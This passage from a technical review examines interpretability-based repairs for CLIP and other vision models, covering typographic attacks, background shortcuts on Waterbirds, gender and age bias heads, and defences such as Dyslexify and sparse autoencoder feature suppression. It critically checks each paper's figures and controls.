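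The table's success rates for unsteered attacks don't match the paper's separate test of the attack words. In the table, these attacks succeed about 39% of the time for all three styles. In the separate test, the average rates over the 12 words with detailed steering results are about 39% for large text, 61% for many small words and 67% for border text. The researchers may have extracted circuits from each style but tested all of them on large-text images, which would explain the difference. If so, the second and third rows do not show how well steering works against the attacks they are labeled with.

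The controls give good evidence that the circuit matters. Steering the same number of randomly chosen connections reduced accuracy about as much as steering the circuit did, but it reduced attack success much less. Steering connections outside the circuit hardly reduced attack success, and steering them strongly up to the middle layers sometimes raised it. Steering only the circuit's early layers reduced attack success substantially, so the text seems to start influencing the answer well before the last layers.

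It is less clear that the repair acts on connections. The paper describes steering as confined to the circuit's connections, but also as changing the sending component's output. If every later component receives the changed output, the repair is closer to the one in *Dyslexify*, although *Dyslexify* switches off whole heads and this repair removes only one direction from a component's output.

The paper also reports no test of a circuit on words other than the one it came from, or against an attacker who knows about the steering. The tests used digital text, and the steering directions are specific to patch positions, so handwritten notes in unexpected places might still fool the model.

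### The RoCOCO retrieval test

A second repair experiment used RoCOCO, a benchmark that tests whether a model finds the right caption for a photograph when some candidates are misleading. RoCOCO inserts words for dangerous things, such as weapons, into captions. The main measure is how often one of these captions ranks among the top results for a harmless image. Żukowska and colleagues steered OpenCLIP's image encoder with the circuits for three weapon classes, at a strength of 0.4, and compared each circuit with the same number of random connections.

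| Circuit | Dangerous caption retrieved (%) | With random connections (%) | Correct caption ranked first (%) | With random connections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.7 | – | 40.4 | – |
| Assault rifle | 5.2 | 9.1 | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| Revolver | 5.7 | 9.2 | 42.0 | 41.5 |
| Rifle | 4.9 | 8.8 | 43.5 | 42.0 |

All three circuits reduced the error by more than half, but random connections achieved about 40% of that reduction, so a good part of the benefit does not depend on finding the right circuit. The paper's main text reports only the results for the real circuits and states that they specifically capture the pathway the attack exploits. The random controls in the appendix support only the weaker conclusion that the circuits contain more of this pathway than random connections do.

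### Do repeated searches find the same circuit?

If a second search finds different connections, a developer cannot know which ones to repair. Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits for each of ten ImageNet classes, using a new sample of 128 images each time. They compared pairs of circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 have a similarity of 80/120 = 0.67. Circuits for the same class scored between 0.6 and 0.8, whereas two random circuits that each kept a tenth of the connections would score about 0.05.

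About a third of the connections (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the searches for a class. Connections from attention heads were the least stable, and most of them appeared in fewer than half of the searches. This is a problem for debugging, because attention heads move information from the patches with text or background to the class token.

Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as real redundancy. They think the model has several partly overlapping circuits that can do the same job, and that each search finds only one of them, as with the two heads. Small differences between samples can change which one it finds.

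The variation could also mean that the data do not determine the circuit. Many connections may have effects close to the threshold, so which ones survive depends on the sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue this for language models in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample, and found that a connection's effect varies greatly from one input to another even when they measure it exactly, so exact patching, as in Vi-CD, does not remove the problem. They recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits differ.

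One result favours this second explanation. Vi-CD's circuits became steadily more similar as the number of images grew from 8 to 128, as we would expect if sampling noise caused much of the variation. Adding images would not reduce redundancy in the network, although it might make the search choose the same route more consistently. Both explanations are probably partly right. To test how much each contributes, a researcher could take two circuits for the same class and ablate the connections unique to each, first separately and then together. If only the joint ablation harms the model, the routes are real backups. If no ablation does much harm, the differences were mostly noise.

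If the model really has redundant routes for misleading text, cutting one leaves another open, so a repair needs to cover the connections found across many searches. If the differences between searches are noise, a repair can focus on the connections that the searches consistently find.

Component overlap also predicts only imperfectly whether two circuits behave alike. Hanna and colleagues compared language-model circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. The circuits' component overlap was 0.58. The category circuit reproduced 61% of the model's performance on the capital task, but the capital circuit reproduced only 20% of its performance on the category task. Comparing circuits therefore requires running each on the other's task as well as counting shared components.

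### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses instability differently, by keeping only the components that a search finds consistently as the image set changes. It runs any existing search method 1,000 times. Each image has a 60% chance of being left out of a run, so a set of 50 images shrinks to about 20. A component enters the certified circuit only if it appears in more than 95% of runs, with a statistical allowance for the limited number of runs. The method saves each image's scores, so the whole procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

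The guarantee says how many images someone could add, remove or replace without overturning the decision to include a component. With deletion probability $p$ and threshold $\tau$, this number is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

When $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 1. Changing one image can only affect the 40% of runs that include it, so a component that appeared in 95% of runs must still appear in at least 55%, a majority. Changing two images could affect 64% of runs, and the component could lose its majority. Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the certified circuit stays unchanged, but their proof shows only that the component keeps its majority. A component that fell to 55% would no longer pass the 95% threshold.

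A guarantee against one change in 50 images is modest, but with 1,000 images per class, the method could tolerate 59 changes and still produce circuits that outperformed the uncertified ones. A more fundamental limitation is that stability does not show that a component is relevant to the object. In the circuit for digital watches, certification removed neurons that responded to hands and wrists, which appear in only some of the photographs. If every photograph of a crocodile included water, a neuron that responds to water could be just as stable as one that responds to teeth, and the method might certify both.

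The largest improvements came from ResNet-101, an older convolutional network. Certified circuits there classified 95% of ImageNet images correctly with 34% of the neurons, while ordinary circuits classified 83% correctly with 70%. The researchers discovered and tested these circuits on the same images, and again counted only images of the circuit's own class. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model scored 7%. Circuits that differ this much from the full model are not faithful to it, and the gap is a sign that each circuit favours its own class. The circuits also scored 98% on ImageNet-O, whose objects belong to none of the model's categories, so a high score there can hardly mean correct recognition.

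Certification made little difference for ViT-B/16, where the best accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points on all five datasets. These circuits consisted of MLP output channels, so the experiment did not test whether certification would stabilise the connections from attention heads, which varied most in Vi-CD. Anani and colleagues certified connections in GPT-2 Small, where the certified circuits kept perfect accuracy on three standard tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections than those from EAP-IG.

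## Repair experiments on background shortcuts and other learned biases

A typographic attack is fairly easy to isolate because researchers can photograph the same scene with and without the written word. Shortcuts learned in training, such as using water to recognise water birds, are harder to separate from the rest of a photograph. Researchers therefore usually compare groups of images and judge a repair by its results on the groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

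### The Waterbirds test

The Waterbirds images combine photographs of birds from one dataset with backgrounds from another. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used 4,795 of these images to tune its repair. Only 240 of them (5%) show a bird on a mismatched background, compared with half of the 5,794 test images.

A model that ignored the bird and classified only the background would get 95% of the tuning images and 50% of the test images right. Random guessing would also get about 50% of the test images right, but it would do so in every group, while the background model's worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

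Most of the repairs below start from zero-shot CLIP, which was not trained on Waterbirds, so if it uses the background, it learned to do so from its original training on web images.

### Removing location heads by hand

Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan descriptions of CLIP's late attention heads and marked those that seemed to encode a geographical location or a type of scene. They then replaced each marked head's direct contribution with its average. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the repair for three sizes of CLIP (ViT-H is the largest).

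| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds over water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Water birds over land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Land birds over water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Land birds over land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| All images | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |
| Worst group | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
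| Worst group, random heads removed | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 48% to 73%, is for ViT-L. Accuracy improved on both mismatched groups in all three models, but it fell by up to 7.5 points on water birds over water, because the background had been good evidence for classifying them.

Removing random heads from ViT-L raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points, while removing the location heads raised it by 25. The random result is the best of five attempts, which favors the control, and some of the random heads may have encoded location. Even so, part of the improvement may not depend on choosing the right heads.

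Worst-group accuracy understates how much the repair reduced ViT-H's reliance on the background. Before the repair, the model's accuracy on water birds was 32.6 percentage points higher over water than over land. The repair cut this gap to 19.0 points, and cut the corresponding gap for land birds from 25.4 to 10.1. But the model still tended to answer "land bird" whatever the background, which kept the worst group's accuracy low. A developer who looked only at the worst group might conclude that the diagnosis was wrong.

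Gandelsman and colleagues knew from the start that the background was the shortcut, and they describe their method as a way to reduce known spurious cues. Their result shows that someone who knows which shortcut a model uses can find attention heads to remove, without retraining the model or labelling images.

### Finding the heads from the model's errors

Yeo and colleagues object that labelling heads by hand takes a lot of work and that two people may label the same head differently. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), compares the model's errors with its correct answers:

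1. Take the images with mismatched backgrounds, and separate those that the model classified correctly from those it got wrong.
2. For each image, calculate what every head added to the score of the model's answer, minus what it added to the score of the other class. Record which head has the highest value.
3. For every head, calculate how often it came top among the wrong answers and how often among the correct ones.
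4. Mark the head as spurious if it came top much more often among the wrong answers, and as a class head if it did so among the correct ones. The difference must exceed one divided by the number of heads that ever came top.

As an invented example, suppose only three heads ever rank first, so the threshold is 33 percentage points. Head A ranks first in 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones, head B in 20% and 60%, and head C in 20% of both. Then A is a spurious head, B is a class head, and the method leaves C alone.

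The method uses only images in which the bird and the background disagree, because a wrong answer on these probably means that the background determined the prediction. When they agree, class heads and spurious heads favour the same answer and are hard to tell apart. Using all the images reduced worst-group accuracy on ViT-B to 15%, because the method misclassified spurious heads as class heads and strengthened them.

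LTC replaces the output of each spurious head with its average. It also strengthens the class heads, in a step that the paper calls knowledge injection. GPT-4o, a language model, lists visual differences between the two classes. CLIP's text encoder turns each pair of contrasting descriptions into two vectors, and their difference, scaled to length one, gives a direction $u$. The output $z$ of every class head then becomes

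$$z' = z + \frac{z \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

which doubles the part of $z$ that lies along $u$. For example, if $z = (3, 4)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, the result is $(6, 4)$.

This step depends on the language model's list. One example pair in the paper is "water background" and "land background", and injecting it would presumably strengthen the shortcut.

### Heads for the background and heads for the association

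Yeo and colleagues also looked for heads that encode the background itself, by asking CLIP to name the background and recording which heads contributed most to correct answers. In ViT-B, the top head differed from the head that LTC had marked as spurious. Removing the background heads reduced CLIP's ability to name backgrounds much more than removing the spurious ones did. When CLIP had to name both the bird and the background, as in "A photo of a landbird on ocean", removing the spurious heads did little harm.

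They conclude that the spurious heads encode the association between background and bird. If so, removing every head with a location label destroys knowledge that the model needs for other tasks, such as describing a scene, when removing the association would be enough.

A person choosing location heads by their labels would have made a different choice. In ViT-L, they would choose the main background head, head 2 of layer 22, because its TextSpan list contains parks, home interiors and subway stations. They would probably overlook the main association head, head 14 of layer 23, because its list begins with dogs, soaring birds and swimming fish.

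The evidence for separate association heads is suggestive but limited. To interpret the heads, the researchers measured how much each word in an image's caption contributed to the match with a head's output. Class heads responded mainly to words for the bird, background heads to words for the scene, and association heads to both. A head that carried both kinds of information without linking them would give the same result. In a similar test on gender and occupation, the researchers found no separate association heads.

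### How much the correction achieved

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Yeo and colleagues' experiments. Ortho-Cali and Roboshot are earlier methods that also need no training. Ortho-Cali adjusts the caption vectors so that a named attribute, here the background, has less influence. Roboshot uses a language model to list helpful and harmful concepts, then adjusts the whole image vector based on them.

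| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Location heads removed by hand | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| Roboshot | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| LTC, removal only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| LTC, injection only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| LTC, both steps | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both steps on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

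Most of LTC's improvement comes from strengthening the class heads. On ViT-L, removing the association head raised accuracy by only 7.3 points, less than removing the location heads by hand, while injection alone raised it by 28.4 points. The method works well partly because it gives the model a better description of the birds, which is useful but doesn't repair the fault. Choosing the right heads still matters, since applying both steps to random heads made every model worse.

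The paper's abstract claims a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over training-free methods. On ViT-L, this holds against unmodified CLIP, which LTC beats by 68% in relative terms, but LTC leads Ortho-Cali by only 1.3 points. That lead could be due to chance, because LTC's ViT-L result had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three different lists of visual differences. LTC was more consistent across model sizes than Ortho-Cali, which failed badly on ViT-H.

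Removing location heads by hand gave 61.8% on ViT-L and 58.7% on ViT-H here, compared with 72.9% and 43.3% in Gandelsman and colleagues' own experiment. The two papers also report different results for the unmodified models, so the captions or other settings probably differ. The two teams may also have labelled different heads as location heads, which would support Yeo and colleagues' objection.

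A harder test is CounterAnimal, which has photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on snow or on grass. CLIP had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads they had found on Waterbirds. LTC raised accuracy in unusual surroundings by between 0.2 and 1.1 points, and all the other methods lowered it. Removing location heads by hand reduced ViT-L's accuracy from 66.1% to 62.5%. LTC's repair therefore transferred only slightly from Waterbirds, a two-class test with artificial backgrounds, to natural photographs.

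### Gender and age

Researchers have used the same approach on social biases. GenderBias-VL is a set of AI-generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. Yeo and colleagues used 25 of the occupations to find the heads and the other 152 to test the repair. They measured the difference in accuracy between pictures of men and pictures of women.

For the ten most biased occupations, LTC reduced the average difference in ViT-B from 74.0 points to 10.0. Applying the same two steps to random heads reduced it to 30.5, about two thirds of the improvement. In ViT-H, the difference fell from 67.7 points to 27.4 with the chosen heads and to 33.4 with random ones. Random heads may have done so well because the researchers picked these ten occupations for their extreme differences, which almost any change to the model is likely to shrink. The results for all occupations are better evidence. In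 ViT-L, LTC reduced the average difference from 12.9 points to 9.8, while random heads raised it to 14.6. However, this measure can't rule out that the difference shrank because accuracy fell for the favoured gender.

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna et al., 2026) tested ViT-L on 25,416 real photographs from FACET, a benchmark that records people's occupation, gender and age group. The model chose among 42 occupations. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. Its predictions depended significantly on gender in 19 occupations and on age in seven.

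To find the heads responsible, they compared each head's average output for an occupation with CLIP's text vectors for that occupation and for gender and age groups. They flagged a head if it was relevant to the occupation and resembled one demographic description clearly more than the others. They also added the occupations and demographic groups to TextSpan's pool of descriptions to see whether these appeared among the best descriptions of the flagged heads.

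They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when predictions do not depend on gender and 1 when the dependence is as strong as possible. Replacing four suspected heads with their averages reduced bias from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Removing random heads from the same layers left bias at 0.381. This comparison favours the suspected heads, because the researchers tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds and kept the one that reduced bias most on the same images without lowering accuracy, but did no such search for the random heads.

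The evidence is much stronger for one of the four heads. Removing only head 4 of layer 23 raised the share of female doctors classified correctly from 13.4% to 26.3% and hardly changed the result for men. It also raised accuracy for female craftspeople from 31.6% to 39.2%. LTC had identified the same head as the main gender head in what appears to be the same version of CLIP, using artificial images and a different search method. This agreement makes it unlikely that the finding is a product of either team's settings.

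With all four heads removed, the model still labelled 55.3% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 36.7% of male doctors. Its accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points. Before the repair, its tendency to label women as nurses had helped it recognise female nurses. Yasser and colleagues present head removal as a way to diagnose bias and advise against relying on it to fix bias.

The method failed for age. Removing three suspected heads changed Cramér's V only from 0.224 to 0.222. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older guards, the largest age difference of any occupation, and the repair did not change the figure for older guards. Age may be spread over more heads, or the search may have missed the right ones. With only 29 older guards, a small effect would also have been hard to detect.

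### Removing one feature from a circuit

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* makes a smaller cut than removing a whole head, using sparse autoencoder features from every layer, including the 6,600 that its researchers labelled by hand. In the residual replacement model, features stand in for the residual stream at each layer, with an error term for what the autoencoder misses. The importance of a connection from feature $u$ to a feature $d$ in the next layer is

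$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the score of the class and $u'$ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. Suppose the "freight car" score rises by 2 for each unit of a freight car feature, which itself rises by 0.5 for each unit of a graffiti feature. If the graffiti feature has an activation of 3 in this image and a median of 0, the connection's importance is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

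To build a circuit, the method selects the few features in the last layer that matter most to the class. It then works back to the first layer, selecting in each layer the features with the strongest connections to those already chosen. The method averages activations over all patches, which keeps the circuit small but means it does not show which attention heads moved the information. The calculation takes a few seconds per image.

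Gradients in ViTs are noisy, so the researchers adapted a technique that corrects them. On 1,500 images, this raised the circuits' faithfulness in an ImageNet-trained ViT from 74.2% to 94.1%. Random circuits scored 30.2%. These figures average over circuits of every size, from empty to complete, so they don't measure how faithful the smallest ones are. The repair experiment used circuits with only three features per layer, few enough for a person to inspect easily.

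The researchers chose seven ImageNet classes with previously reported shortcuts. For each class, they built the circuit of a single image, found the feature for the shortcut, and removed it. The features included graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus for koalas, bird feeders for hummingbirds, and tennis courts for rackets.

They then tested how well the class score separated images of the object from images that contained only the shortcut, such as graffiti without a freight car. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the object scores higher than a randomly chosen image of the shortcut. Average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (84.9% before and 84.8% after). SpuFix, an earlier method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917.

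A single image per class was thus enough to achieve most of what SpuFix did. The comparison lacks a control that removes another feature of the same circuit, such as wheels for the freight car. If removing that feature also raised the AUC, the improvement would not be specific to the shortcut.

### Compared with retraining

Yeo and colleagues also tested three methods that train a small network on top of CLIP without changing CLIP itself. The simplest is an ordinary two-layer classifier, which is close to retraining the last layer. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a similar classifier but reweights the data by repeating difficult images. In the version tested, these were the images that CLIP predicted had a mismatched background, and each counted 90 or 100 times. The third method, a contrastive adapter, adjusts CLIP's output. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

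| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, known backgrounds | 73.3 / 74.6 | 74.6 / 84.1 | 71.3 / 74.9 |
| LTC, predicted backgrounds | 61.8 / 72.0 | 75.5 / 84.0 | 73.7 / 77.4 |
| Ordinary classifier | 35.2 / 78.5 | 62.5 / 86.3 | 56.2 / 85.2 |
| JTT | 72.3 / 87.2 | 81.6 / 90.9 | 85.7 / 91.4 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.2 / 86.9 | 83.7 / 89.3 | 87.5 / 91.3 |
| JTT followed by LTC | 86.4 / 91.2 | 89.6 / 92.6 | 89.1 / 92.8 |

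Retraining alone does not reliably remove the shortcut. The ordinary classifier on ViT-B had lower worst-group accuracy than unmodified CLIP (35.2% compared with 49.7%), as we would expect if nearly all its training images had matching backgrounds. Training with reweighting or an adapter usually beat LTC by a wide margin. Part of that advantage may have little to do with the shortcut, because training also teaches the model which species the benchmark counts as water birds. Applying LTC to a model already trained with JTT gave the best results, adding 3.4 to 14.1 points to worst-group accuracy. When labelled data are available, component repair is therefore more useful as an addition to retraining than as a substitute.

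The methods need different labels. All three trained methods need the correct class of every training image, and in this comparison they also had true background labels for a validation set. LTC needs the class and background of each image used to find the heads, but CLIP can predict the background, and 20% of the labels were sometimes enough. Removing heads by hand requires no labelled images except to check the result, but someone has to read the description of every late head and know which property to look for.

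The original form of JTT repeats the training images that a first model misclassifies, so the training set needs no background labels. But tuning the method still requires a small validation set with those labels, so someone has to know about the shortcut beforehand.

### Did any of these studies find an unsuspected shortcut?

In all four studies, the researchers knew the shortcut or the type of bias before they looked inside the model. Waterbirds contains its shortcut by design, the seven ImageNet shortcuts came from earlier work, and gender bias in CLIP was already well documented. LTC does not need a person to label heads, but someone has to define groups of images in which the suspected cue conflicts with the class.

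Yasser and colleagues reported some less familiar errors. For example, the model labelled 38.6% of female craftspeople as sellers, compared with 14.2% of male craftspeople. But they found this by counting errors for each gender, which requires no access to the model's components. The head analysis came afterwards and helped explain the difference.

Roboshot instead asks a language model to suggest shortcuts. It barely reduced gender bias in the ten occupations where ViT-L and ViT-H did worst, and Yeo and colleagues suspect that safeguards in the language model prevented it from naming gender as a likely problem.

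Feature circuits are the most promising of these methods for finding new shortcuts, because a graffiti feature can appear in the circuit for a freight car even if nobody was looking for it. The experiment did not test this, since the researchers already knew that each of the seven classes had a shortcut. A fairer test would use classes with no reported shortcut. The researchers would pick out any suspicious feature in the circuit, then collect photographs that show the cue without the object and check whether the model still names the object.

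## Repair experiments on misleading text in images

CLIP's weakness to misleading text became known in 2021, when Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI found neurons in a ResNet version of CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes three of the repairs that followed, all of which need training. Materzyńska and colleagues (2022) learned a transformation of CLIP's output. PAINT (2022) retrains the model on synthetic attacks and then blends the new weights with the old ones. Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix (2023) leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and learns one extra token to place before the class name in every caption.

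All three teams also published test images that later studies use. The Disentangling set, from Materzyńska and colleagues, has 180 photographs of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes. The PAINT set has 110, so each photograph accounts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. RTA-100, from Azuma and Matsui, has 1,000 images in 100 categories.

These repairs can be made without knowing how CLIP reads text. Newer ones first find the attention heads or features that represent written words, then switch them off.

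### How Dyslexify finds the heads

*Dyslexify*, by Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, covers five versions of OpenCLIP, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG. The researchers pasted a wrong class name at a random place on each photograph in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they then trained one linear probe on the class token to predict the object and another to predict the pasted word.

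The object probe improved gradually with depth. The word probe did badly in the early layers, then improved sharply in the second half of the network, exceeding 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five models. Attention blocks raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP blocks tended to lower it, so the researchers searched only among attention heads.

To rank the heads, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. If $A_t(x)$ is the weight that the head gives to patch $t$ when it updates the class token for image $x$, the score is

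$$T = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

where $D$ is the set of images. (The paper sums over images instead of averaging, which gives the same ranking.) The score leaves out the attention that the class token pays to itself. In ViT-B/16 the text covered the bottom two rows of the grid, or 28 of 196 patches, so a head with no interest in text would score about 14%. Most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network.

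Head 5 of layer 6 scored highest in ViT-B. It attended more to the patches when an image had text on it, and more to the class token otherwise. It also attended strongly to some unaltered ImageNet photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks and copyright tags. This suggests that the head responds to real text as well as to the pasted words.

The search for the circuit then works as follows:

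1. Take the head with the highest score that the search has not yet tried.
2. Set what it writes to the class token to zero, along with the output of every head already in the circuit. Leave the patch tokens alone.
3. If accuracy on the attacked images does not improve, skip the head.
4. If accuracy on clean images is now at least one percentage point below that of the original model, stop without adding the head. Otherwise, add it to the circuit.
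5. Stop after ten skips in a row.

In an invented example, clean accuracy starts at 80% and attacked accuracy at 50%. Removing head A raises attacked accuracy to 55% and leaves clean accuracy at 79.8%, so the search adds A to the circuit. Removing B as well changes nothing, so the search skips B. Removing C instead of B raises attacked accuracy to 58% but lowers clean accuracy to 78.9%, and the search ends with only A in the circuit.

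Like an ablation sweep, this search can miss heads that back each other up.

### Shifting attention instead of removing it

To test whether these heads carry the word to the class token, Hufe and colleagues fixed the class token's attention to itself at a chosen value $\alpha$ in each head and rescaled its attention to the patches so that the total stayed at one. For example, if a head gives 0.6 to the class token and 0.1 and 0.3 to two patches, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 changes the patch weights to 0.2 and 0.6. At $\alpha = 1$, the class token receives nothing from the patches through that head.

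Raising $\alpha$ in the circuit's heads weakened the attack, and lowering $\alpha$ strengthened it. For an image of a firearm with the word "banana" on it, the model originally gave "banana" 96.8% and "firearm" 3.2%. With the defence, "firearm" rose to 75.4%.

An effect in both directions is better evidence than an ablation alone, because damage to the network would not normally make an attack work better. But the test changes attention to every patch, including those that show the object, and *Dyslexify* does not report the same test on other heads.

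### Gains and costs

The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the repair. ImageNet-100-Typo is the set with pasted class names. The last column gives accuracy on IIIT5K, a test in which the model has to pick the word in an image from a short list.

| Model | Heads removed | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Typo | ImageNet-100 (clean) | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
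| ViT-B | 8 | 56.3 → 68.3 | 53.9 → 85.0 | 58.2 → 72.7 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 54.4 → 71.0 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 61.8 → 76.4 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 53.1 → 68.3 | 45.6 → 72.2 | 49.1 → 70.9 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-g | 29 | 50.0 → 62.0 | 57.8 → 67.2 | 55.5 → 71.8 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.0 → 72.9 | 48.3 → 68.3 | 47.3 → 69.1 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

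The repair improved every model's accuracy on every attacked set. On ImageNet-100-Typo, the attack lowered ViT-B's accuracy by 27.4 points, and removing eight attention heads recovered 19.9 points. The researchers chose the heads using digital text, so the gains on photographed sticky notes are more convincing than those on digital text. Accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images hardly changed. The largest loss on any clean set was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on a test of recognizing aircraft models.

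The loss of reading ability is much larger, between 12 and 31 points. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their "dyslexic" models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of being able to read. These models would be a poor choice for recognising products by their packaging.

The paper appears to miscount attention heads when it reports circuit size. It says the circuits contain between 4.5% and 10.1% of all heads, and it lists 288 heads for ViT-L, or 12 in each of 24 layers. ViT-L has 16 heads per layer, or 384 in total. The totals for the three larger models are also based on 12 heads per layer. If only the totals are wrong, the circuits are an even smaller share of the heads than the paper claims. If the search covered only 12 heads per layer, it missed a quarter of the heads in these four models, and a complete search might do better.

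### Compared with simpler defences

Hufe and colleagues trained Defense-Prefix on the same ImageNet-100-Typo images and compared the two methods on ViT-L.

| ViT-L | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100 | Food-101 | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.4 | 50.6 | 61.8 | 79.8 | 90.5 | 36.4 |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.2 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 81.7 | 89.8 | 32.9 |
| Dyslexify | 71.0 | 60.6 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 89.3 | 34.6 |

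Dyslexify scored higher on RTA-100 and PAINT, but Defense-Prefix scored higher on Disentangling, with 82.78% against 60.56%. The gap is 40 of 180 photographs, too large to attribute to chance. However, this advantage seems to be specific to ViT-L. In a later re-evaluation on the same benchmark, Defense-Prefix scored 84.4% with ViT-B, 67.2% with ViT-H, 60.0% with ViT-g and 50.0% with ViT-bigG, below the figures that Dyslexify reports for all four.

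At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers also tested a cruder method on ImageNet-100-Typo, running a text detector on each image and blurring whatever it found. Accuracy rose to between 68.5% and 80.8%, beating Dyslexify on all five models, by 1.7 points for ViT-B and 10.8 for ViT-g. Blurring changed accuracy on clean images by less than 0.3 points. The detector has to run on every image, while removing heads adds no computation once the search is over, and the researchers note that blurring reveals nothing about the model. These drawbacks matter little to a developer who only wants to stop the attack. However, the comparison covers only printed words in three common fonts, and a text detector may have more trouble with handwriting or odd angles.

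### A skin cancer classifier

The test most relevant to safety used WhyLesionCLIP, a skin lesion classifier built on OpenCLIP's ViT-L. The researchers pasted misleading labels onto the images, such as the word "benign" on a malignant lesion. They chose the heads using ISIC2019, where the task is to tell benign from malignant lesions. The table again shows accuracy before and after the repair.

| Test set | Clean images | Attacked images |
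|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 → 77.5 | 55.2 → 70.9 |
| Melanoma | 84.1 → 84.4 | 62.1 → 81.4 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 → 32.5 | 19.7 → 26.5 |
| HAM10k | 35.7 → 40.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |

The attack lowered the model's accuracy by up to about 22 points, and the repair recovered up to 19.3. On the Melanoma set, the repair brought accuracy almost back to normal. Recovery was weaker on HAM10k, where the model has to choose among seven diagnoses and does poorly even without an attack. ISIC2019, the set that guided the repair, includes many images from HAM10k and BCN20k, so those two sets are not fully independent of it.

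The experiment shows that a specialised model can inherit the weakness from the CLIP model it is built on, and that the same kind of repair still works. It is weaker evidence about clinical risk, because all the text was added digitally and someone would need a reason to do that in practice. Medical images also contain useful text, such as the "R" that marks the right side of an X-ray, and a repaired model may no longer be able to use it.

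### Suppressing sparse autoencoder features

Joseph and colleagues removed individual features instead of whole attention heads. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of a CLIP ViT-B/32 and looked for text features in the last layer. They selected a feature if its average activation was at least 1 higher on ImageNet-100 images with added text than on the same images without it. They then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a feature already selected. This gave 495 features out of 49,152, about 1%, which they set to zero.

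| ViT-B/32, accuracy (%) | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Features suppressed | 72 | 67 | 79 |
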